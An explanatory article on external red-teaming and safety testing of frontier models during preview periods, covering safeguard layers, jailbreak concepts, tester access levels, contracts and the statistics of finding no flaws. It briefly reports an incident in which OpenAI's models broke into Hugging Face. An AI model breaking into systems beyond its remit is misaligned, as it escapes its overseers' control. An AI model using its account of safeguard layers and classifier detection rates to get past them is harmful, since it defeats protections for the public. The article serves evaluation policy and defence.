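# External security testing during a frontier model's preview period, and what it can establish

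## Preview periods, external testers and the claim they are asked to support

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, usually a large language model. Developers normally test such a model and then release it to the public. In 2026, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic released several of their strongest models first, or only, to a small group of users. A model's preview period is the time when it is finished or nearly finished but available only to selected users. Outside specialists continue testing the model and its safeguards during this period, and their findings can affect whether and in what form the developer releases it to the public.

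OpenAI announced testing of this kind on 26 June 2026, when it opened its GPT-5.6 models to a group of partners. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the models' tests and safeguards, states that safeguard testing had already been more intensive than for any earlier release and that "we are continuing to test during the preview period". OpenAI limited its conclusion to the preview period, for which it judged the safeguards sufficient, and promised an updated card for the general release. The general release followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. What testing in such an interval can show depends on who does it and on which part of the phrase "safe to deploy" the result has to support.

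### What a preview is

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave partners access instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, or working attacks that use those flaws. Under the terms of access, partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the partner programme, which began with firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number of initial partners at roughly 50 and announced about 150 more.

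GPT-5.5-Cyber was a different kind of preview because it restricted access to looser safeguards. OpenAI offered this variant to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May 2026, two weeks after releasing the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least and comes with stronger identity checks. OpenAI trained the variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

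The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was limiting the preview to "a small group of trusted partners" at the US government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put their number at 20. According to Park, in *The Federal Gate*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that an executive order signed that month asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before public release. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the strongest path to a wide release within weeks, but objected to it as a long-term default because it keeps the tools from users and cyber defenders.

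OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still get their normal work done, since safeguards sometimes block or delay harmless requests. Twenty partners doing normal work can provide good evidence of that, but much less evidence of how well the safeguards withstand a determined attacker, because few of the partners have any reason to try to break them.

### Who has access

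Accounts of "outside testing" can easily conflate three groups of people. One group, preview customers, uses the model to secure its own software. In its May progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. This is good evidence of the model's skill and of the state of Cloudflare's code, but not of whether safeguards would stop a stranger with bad intentions.

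Specialists whom the developer hires or invites do a different job. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026, updated 9 July) reports that four private firms attacked the model's safeguards, with access from 3 June. They therefore started more than three weeks before the preview. Other specialists measure what a model can do; the security lab Irregular, for instance, tested Sol's offensive skills. Bounty hunters, whom a developer pays for qualifying flaws, also belong in this group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them, because staff know their own systems deeply while outsiders bring independence and specialised expertise.

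The last group is government institutes. The two that test most frontier models are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the company's work with both institutes separately from the third-party assessments for which it offers payment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* defines the institute's role as evaluating what frontier models can do and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". The institute also attacks safeguards, as it did over several rounds with GPT-5.6.

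One organisation can belong to two groups. Anthropic cited Mozilla among the external testers of Mythos Preview because Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its own Firefox browser, which is work a customer would do. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner in Glasswing, and Engadget reported that Amazon was also among the companies that warned the authorities about ways around the safeguards of later Anthropic models, shortly before Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model. Readers who see a well-known name in a list of testers should therefore check what that organisation did.

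### What they test, and how much they can see

An imaginary cookery assistant will do to explain the terms. Its owner has forbidden it to give out dessert recipes.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or switched off, because otherwise the tester could not tell a refusal from an inability. This is why developers lend some evaluators "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, and why AISI disables some safety filters for its tests. In a safeguard test, also called red-teaming, the safeguards stay on and the tester tries to get prohibited output anyway. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats the two as separate claims that need separate set-ups. Neither result can stand in for the other, because how capable a model is does not determine how well it is guarded.

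The safeguard stack is the whole set of protections around a model. One common part of it is the classifier, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers; in the kitchen, it would be a filter that reads each reply and labels it "dessert" or "not dessert". The GPT-5.6 stack, as OpenAI described it, works in this order:

- Training comes first: OpenAI trained all three models to refuse prohibited requests.
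- In Sol and Terra, classifiers read the model's activations, the internal numerical states that it passes through while it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has cleared or blocked it.
- For all three models, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity and hands them to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which blocks high-risk answers.
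- Repeated suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to review, restrict or ban an account.
- Access rules reserve the most sensitive help for verified users.

OpenAI needs several layers because each one leaks. On its own deliberately difficult test set, the real-time monitoring caught 81.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a model is meant to refuse dessert recipes, wording that gets it to produce only a cheesecake recipe is a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak is universal if the same wording also works for pies, puddings and ice cream without being redesigned.

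OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the company argues that an attack becomes exponentially harder if every exchange needs a separate jailbreak. This argument has its full force only if failure carries a penalty, such as the loss of the account. Suppose an attacker gets past the safeguards nine times out of ten, independently each time, and needs fifty successes. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. If the attacker can try again after each failure, fifty successes take about 56 tries on average. The account-level layer therefore matters more than its place near the end of the list might suggest.

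Testers also differ in how much of the machinery they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this into three depths:

| Access | What the tester gets | In the cookery example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The tester types a request and reads the reply or refusal |
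| Grey-box | Some inside information, such as classifier responses or the probabilities behind each word | The tester also sees that the filter labelled the request "dessert" |
| White-box | Full access to activations and classifiers, and freedom to retrain the model | The tester can open up the filter and the assistant and alter both |

The depth of a tester's access is separate from whether the safeguards are running. Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model, or one with its classifiers switched off, as black-box if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. A reader therefore cannot tell from "black-box" alone whether a tester faced all of the safeguards or none. For GPT-5.6, the four firms and UK AISI saw classifier labels in real time, which an ordinary attacker cannot. OpenAI calls this grey-box access in UK AISI's case.

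### Five claims inside "safe to deploy"

Charnock and colleagues observe that companies increasingly use external results to show that a model is safe enough to release. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies moving from such results to a decision as a key challenge. This is difficult partly because "safe to deploy" combines at least five claims, and a single test seldom bears on more than one or two of them.

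1. The developer knows the model's dangerous capabilities. Capability evaluations bear on this claim. If they showed convincingly that a model could do nothing dangerous, weak safeguards would hardly matter. OpenAI cannot say that of GPT-5.6: it treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below the top of its scale. The other four claims then have to carry more of the weight.

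2. The safeguards hold against the attackers who matter. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them cost considerable time and effort to find. The claim is thus about cost to a particular kind of attacker. OpenAI's list runs from mid-tier states and criminal groups down to small, poorly funded groups that attack weakly defended targets indiscriminately. UK AISI recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards have to achieve; otherwise nobody can say whether a jailbreak that took a week to find counts as a pass or a failure. A preview lowers the bar, since only vetted partners hold accounts. Safeguards that suffice for twenty partners may not suffice for the public.

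3. What outsiders tested is what the public gets. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model, the trained artefact, from a system, which includes the interface, the safety filters and the setting around it. Most safeguards belong to the system. A safeguard result therefore holds for one configuration, and it supports a release only if that is the deployed configuration: the exact combination of model version, safeguards and settings that users receive. The two can drift apart. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem, The Decoder reported, kept the institute from verifying how well the final version held up. A retest, in which the tester checks after a fix that the weakness has gone, settles the matter only when it runs on the released version.

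4. The developer notices failures after release and fixes them fast. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or multi-step attack, and it maintains a rapid-response process to reproduce and repair newly discovered jailbreaks. Testing in a preview can show how quickly the company repairs a flaw that a cooperative tester has reported. It is a poor guide to how quickly the company would notice a flaw that an attacker had found and kept quiet about.

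5. The harm from what still gets through is tolerable. Here the two companies reached different conclusions about different models within five weeks of each other. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos, and it kept that model from the public. OpenAI argued in June that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so that broad access would help defenders more than attackers. Much here depends on the world outside the model. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to open-source maintainers by late May, the maintainers had patched 75, though most were still well within the usual 90-day window. The same jailbreak does more damage while such flaws stay open, and a red team that measures how long a jailbreak takes to find has not measured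 that damage.

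## How access, payment and publication are arranged

AI developers and their external testers set their terms in contracts that are usually confidential. Public information about these contracts comes from system cards, a few contract excerpts, companies' answers to surveys, and four studies that collected such material. The studies all describe practice before the GPT-5.6 preview, mostly in 2025.

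Charnock and colleagues published their taxonomy of access in January 2026. They compiled it from public evaluation reports, existing standards, research literature and discussions with experts, and they caution that companies may give different access from what is publicly known. In the same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compared today's outside assessments with audits in older industries and proposed a stricter regime in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the co-authors work at Apollo Research and METR, which test models for developers. They know the arrangements first-hand, though their employers could also gain from more auditing.

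In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled a table of external tests at eight companies. Its entries come from company documents and a survey, so some rely only on what a company said. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, and on three online workshops held from October to December 2025. Google supported the project, which covered the security risks of giving access to private evaluators and independent researchers, but not to government regulators.

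### Choosing the tester and signing the contract

The developer decides who tests its model unless a government intervenes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate". Google DeepMind picks testers for their expertise and does not name them individually, and xAI did not name those it commissioned for Grok 4. Outsiders cannot judge whether anonymous testers were competent or independent. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will shop around for favourable auditors, and they propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

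The developer also chooses the type of assessment. OpenAI uses three: independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods; reviews of OpenAI's methods; and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. It chose a review for gpt-oss, its models with freely downloadable weights, when testing whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked assessors to criticise the method. The process took several weeks. OpenAI changed its retraining procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but it still relies on the developer's measurements.

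OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and in November 2025 the company published illustrative excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt allows an assessor to use the results for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public and anything the assessor discovered by using that model. A preview for twenty partners is not a release to the general public, so under this wording the restriction still applies during the preview. If the model were never released more widely, its testers would stay bound much longer, although another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

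Testers need confidentiality too. A developer that keeps an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them, and a good score on those questions would then mean little. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act, bars signatories from storing or analysing a test's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. Anthropic gives external evaluators access to its models without retaining their data, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. In safeguard tests, however, the developer needs records of successful attacks to fix the weaknesses. Google DeepMind's testers share their prompts and the model's answers where both sides have agreed.

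### Which model, and with what inside information

Once the contract is signed, the developer sets up an endpoint, the connection through which the tester sends requests, and decides which version of the model to serve there. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, had received both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final launch candidates. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI reported that it released the same version that its last round of safety evaluations had covered, which is the most useful arrangement for anyone relying on the results.

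Developers also have security reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk, from theft of the model to access that persists after the engagement ends. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and document rooms on the developer's premises. Testers can also work through an interface that exposes some internal values while the model stays on the developer's servers.

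Access to the model is of limited use without information about it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish information about training data, the deployment configuration, the developer's internal evaluations, and safety measures, and they grade how much of each a developer discloses. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no statement about the results, a substantial one adds the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts. METR once received a minimal disclosure from OpenAI, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can take such a statement as reassurance that it has not missed something the developer already knew, but cannot use it to find faults in the developer's own tests.

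Evaluators who lack information can also judge a model to be safer than it is. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge, or because its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message, contains an instruction to refuse. An evaluator who has not seen the system prompt may be unable to tell which explanation is correct.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels:

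| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the option to switch off filters | System prompt, list of safeguards, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds retraining on the tester's data, word probabilities and classifier responses | Adds detailed descriptions of internal tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
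| AL3 | White-box: adds activations and full access to classifiers | Adds full internal reports, filter thresholds and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or cases where the release decision depends on the result |

They consider AL2 clearly within reach for the leading companies. It includes the classifier labels that testers of GPT-5.6 saw, but also retraining and word probabilities. As of January 2026 they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The levels are descriptive, and a company can mix them, for instance by giving deep access to the model but very little information. A report that a tester had "AL2 access" would therefore still need to specify what access and information the tester had.

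### How long testers get

Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's table shows how much the arrangements varied in 2025. The duration for Anthropic in the table below comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Publication by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Pre-release snapshot | After company review and possible redaction |
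| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only version without filters | After company approval; free for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Model with safety filters disabled | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only version without filters | After company review and possible redaction |
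| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only version without filters | Free after release |

Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer of more than five weeks contradicts this, but nobody else can confirm the answer because xAI did not name its evaluators.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They run the tests they already have and usually lack the time to design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. A low score after a short test may therefore mean only that the evaluator had not yet worked out how to get the model to perform at its best. Deeper access can make up for some of the shortage of time. An evaluator who sees only answers has to ask the same question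 many times to learn how often the model gets it right, whereas seeing the probabilities the model assigns to words gives a more precise estimate from fewer runs.

Longer testing delays the release, and because developers keep working on a model during those four weeks, the version tested may be quite different from the one released. A preview helps somewhat, since testing can continue on a nearly finished model. The four firms that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards from 3 June had 17 weekdays before the preview opened and, if they kept their access throughout, 26 before the general release on 9 July. Without the preview, they would have had less than the Code's 20 days.

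OpenAI reported that external safety tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely among its staff, while xAI and Z.ai reported finishing external tests of their models before wide internal deployment. Tests that end after internal deployment can still inform the public release, but they come too late to prevent harm the model might already have done inside the company.

### Reporting, fixing and testing again

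Testers decide what to report, but the developer usually rates how serious each finding is. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic then tried to reproduce on the snapshots and the final version. At Google DeepMind, internal experts received the testers' raw data and assigned the severity ratings. Developers know their own systems best, but a company that rates findings about its own model can label a serious flaw moderate without changing any facts, and a tester who never sees the rating cannot dispute it.

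When CAISI and UK AISI worked with OpenAI in 2025, they had much more access and information than an ordinary user. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, content policies and classifier scores. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and reported them to OpenAI, which fixed both within one business day. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the institutes' work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse with "concrete improvements" to the company's systems.

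One business day is fast, but it is not a good benchmark for every finding. Engineers can often fix an ordinary software flaw in one specific place. A jailbreak exploits the way a model or classifier responds to language, so a fix may block the reported wording but miss close variants, or it may start blocking harmless requests. Safeguard testers therefore need repeated access so they can try again on the next version.

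Only the developer can reopen the endpoint, so the developer decides whether a retest happens. Without a retest, the published record may list a problem as fixed when the tester knows only that it reported the problem. A configuration fault similarly kept UK AISI from checking the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Even a successful retest goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a frequently updated product, that can happen within days.

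### Who approves the text

OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish about unreleased models. It says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. For the system card, OpenAI writes its own summary of the evaluator's findings and asks the evaluator to check the facts. OpenAI and the evaluator agree on longer excerpts or write them together, but OpenAI has the final say over what goes in the card. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published their own reports after such a review.

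Once a model is public, evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the released version. This permission does not cover everything they learned earlier. The public version has its safeguards on and shows no classifier labels, so a tester who measured the model's full abilities on a helpful-only version cannot simply repeat that work and publish it.

Brundage and colleagues point out that the public record rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. The contract excerpts from OpenAI make the contract's terms confidential, so a tester whose text was rejected might not be free to explain why. The paper proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the complete report, and the public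 would receive a redacted one.

A published result is also hard to use if it leaves out how the test was done. OpenAI's list of what assessments should disclose is a good checklist for readers: the system tested, the tools it could use and the software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors payment in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline on principle. The company states that payment never depends on the result. Google DeepMind also pays its external evaluators for their time.

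A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to pass a model, but testers still want the developer to hire them again. Bounty hunters earn money only by finding qualifying flaws, so they have no reason to be lenient, but they also have little reason to document attacks that failed.

The largest known payment is from Anthropic to the consulting firm Accenture. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would embed Accenture evaluators and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that such work should be funded from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives to payment by the audited company are urgently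 needed. Until these exist, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies.

### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two definitions the document starts from. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the conditions it covers and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it has to state what risk remains.

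OpenAI wants outsiders to work in four areas:

1. Safety cases. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to the conditions it set. They would also ask whether training methods reward a model for deception or for getting round restrictions.
2. Safeguards. With grey-box access, assessors would test whether the protections withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving dangerous help in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic operating conditions.
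3. The company's own evaluations. Outsiders would audit its tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, for AI that improves itself, and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.
4. Serious incidents. Outsiders would investigate them independently, as METR and Redwood Research did after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

*OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists the seven principles. Under these principles, the developer and assessors agree the scope in advance and record the safety claims under test. Assessors receive access in proportion to the task, within limits that protect intellectual property. They use transparent methods, have proven expertise and independence, and keep sensitive material confidential. They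 include practical recommendations for fixes in their reports and publish responsibly. Developers would get time to fix a finding before publication and could ask for redactions.

This offer is broader than the arrangements in the 2025 contract excerpts, which concerned assessments before deployment. The new reviews are meant to be longer and to run independently of any particular release. Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. Giving developers time to fix a flaw before details are published is also normal practice in computer security, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would mainly help attackers.

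The objections concern who controls the assessment. If the developer and the assessor agree beforehand on which claims to test, the assessor may do excellent work but only on questions the developer is comfortable with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Redaction raises a similar problem. A developer can reasonably ask for the details of an attack to be removed, but it could use the same procedure to remove an embarrassing conclusion, and an assessor who hopes for further work will find it hard to refuse.

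Other critics compared the document with an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later, Constantin reported, OpenAI named no partner and set no access terms, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. The company signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged that these agreements fell far short of the promise.

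### Who can require a test

All of these arrangements so far depend on the developer's consent. In the United States, federal testing is formally voluntary under both the executive order of 2 June 2026 and the framework that followed in August, but a government request can be hard to refuse. OpenAI restricted the GPT-5.6 preview because the government asked it to, and Anthropic's Fable 5 came under export controls the same summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do and promised the company's support for state legislation until Congress acts.

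State laws already require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for critical incidents, as the news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can establish whether a company keeps its promises, but several models may come out between audits.

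The European Union comes closest to requiring external tests of individual models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also commit to letting qualified independent evaluators assess those models, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe to another or could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

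The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly. It names best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods as standards. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their own reading, and they note that following best practice may not be enough to comply. A company that wants to do the minimum could offer black-box access and a short list of safeguards and call that appropriate, and an evaluator would find little in the text to support an objection.

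The British government has its own testing institute, but developers have no statutory duty to submit their models to it. Politicians are debating whether to introduce one, and events in September 2026 showed what can happen without it.

### The models that UK AISI did not receive

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September without first submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model.

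On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions before publication, so the only explanations on record came from the US government.

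The White House gave two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models from British testers. A senior official told Politico that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The other reason was security. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is plausible for models that are good at finding software flaws, since each additional holder could leak them. But if the policy covered every new model, it had not stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-5.6 that summer.

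The request was for a delay, but a delay can leave a tester no time to assess a model before its release. Sonnet 4.5's evaluators had at most a week in 2025. If American authorities had gone first in so short a period, UK AISI could have started only after the release, when attackers could already have exploited any flaw it found.

The White House soon withdrew the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could then give Britain early access again without going against the administration's wishes. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). OpenAI and Anthropic can still refuse that access.

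## What finding a flaw, or finding none, allows one to infer

A single working jailbreak refutes the claim that a model's safeguards hold, and the developer can confirm the finding by running the jailbreak again. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only if we assume that the testers had enough skill and time and the right ideas. Software testing has the same limit. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a paper on drawing statistical conclusions from software tests, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none.

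OpenAI aims only to make universal jailbreaks hard to find. Whether a single jailbreak refutes a claim that they are hard to find depends on how much effort it took. The claim may well stand if a skilled team needed 500 hours, but not if it needed only an afternoon. A search that finds no flaws can put an upper limit on how fast people like the testers find them, though it cannot show that there are none.

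### The limit that an empty search sets

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The conventional 95% upper limit on λ is the rate above which this chance drops below 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also used in fuzzing, which tests software by having a program feed it huge numbers of generated inputs. *MC²* (2022) compares the rule with other limits for cases with no successes.

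If a search of 1,000 hours, roughly the length of one real bounty, finds nothing, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.003 per hour. The average time to a success is then at least about 330 hours, but some attackers could succeed much sooner. At exactly that rate, about 11% would succeed within their first 40 hours.

If 10,000 people each spend ten hours attacking the model after release, they put in 100,000 hours, and the same limit on the success rate allows up to about 300 successes. That is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But the test does little to rule out worrying numbers below that bound. If the true rate were 0.0003 per hour, the public would find about 30 jailbreaks in those 100,000 hours, yet a 1,000-hour test would still find nothing 74% of the time.

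| Hours of testing without a success | Upper limit on successes per hour | Upper limit on successes in 100,000 attacker-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

Testers would have to put in three times as many hours as the attackers to limit the expected number of successful attacks after release to one, which no preview with a few dozen testers can do.

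One success in 1,000 hours of testing, rather than none, would raise the upper limit on the success rate only from 3 to about 4.7 per 1,000 hours. The lower limit would also rise above zero. A developer that reports one jailbreak after long testing has therefore not necessarily built weaker safeguards than a developer that reports none, and the number of hours is as important as the number of findings.

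The number of hours is uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports on a red-teaming programme for a set of classifiers, estimated the total effort from usage logs and a survey of participants, and warned that people may overstate the time they spent. If testers reported 1,000 hours but worked only 500, the limit would double to 0.006.

### When attackers differ from testers

The limit carries over to a release only if an hour of attack is about as likely to find a flaw after the release as it was in the test. Some differences favour the developer, because most members of the public are less skilled than professional red-teamers, and testers with grey-box access see classifier labels that attackers do not. Other differences make the limit far too optimistic.

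The most obvious difference is skill. If people more capable than any of the testers account for just 1% of the 100,000 hours of attack, the test provides no evidence about those 1,000 hours. Böhme applies the same condition to fuzzing, where statistical claims hold only for inputs that the particular fuzzer can generate.

Attackers also share their methods. The figure of 300 is the number of discoveries, but thousands of people who couldn't find a jailbreak themselves can use a single published one. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that people who find jailbreaks may not want to misuse the model themselves but can still enable others to do so. When jailbreaks can be shared, the time until the first one circulates matters more than the total number discovered.

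The assumption of a constant rate fails if attackers learn. Suppose a safeguard can't be bypassed without first studying it for 100 hours. If fifty testers spend 20 hours each and five others spend 200 hours each, and all of them fail, both groups will report 1,000 hours without a success. The formula gives the same limit for both, although the first group could not have succeeded. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this effect in fuzzers that use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. The chance of finding a given error rose over time, and estimators designed for searches without learning substantially understated the risk. An engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety she thought she already had.

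Hours are a poor measure of effort when attackers or testers use AI agents. An attacker who runs 100 agents for ten hours puts in 1,000 agent-hours. Readers cannot apply a limit expressed in human hours to such an attacker unless they know how many human hours an agent-hour is worth. Testers who use agents should therefore report attempts and computing costs alongside time.

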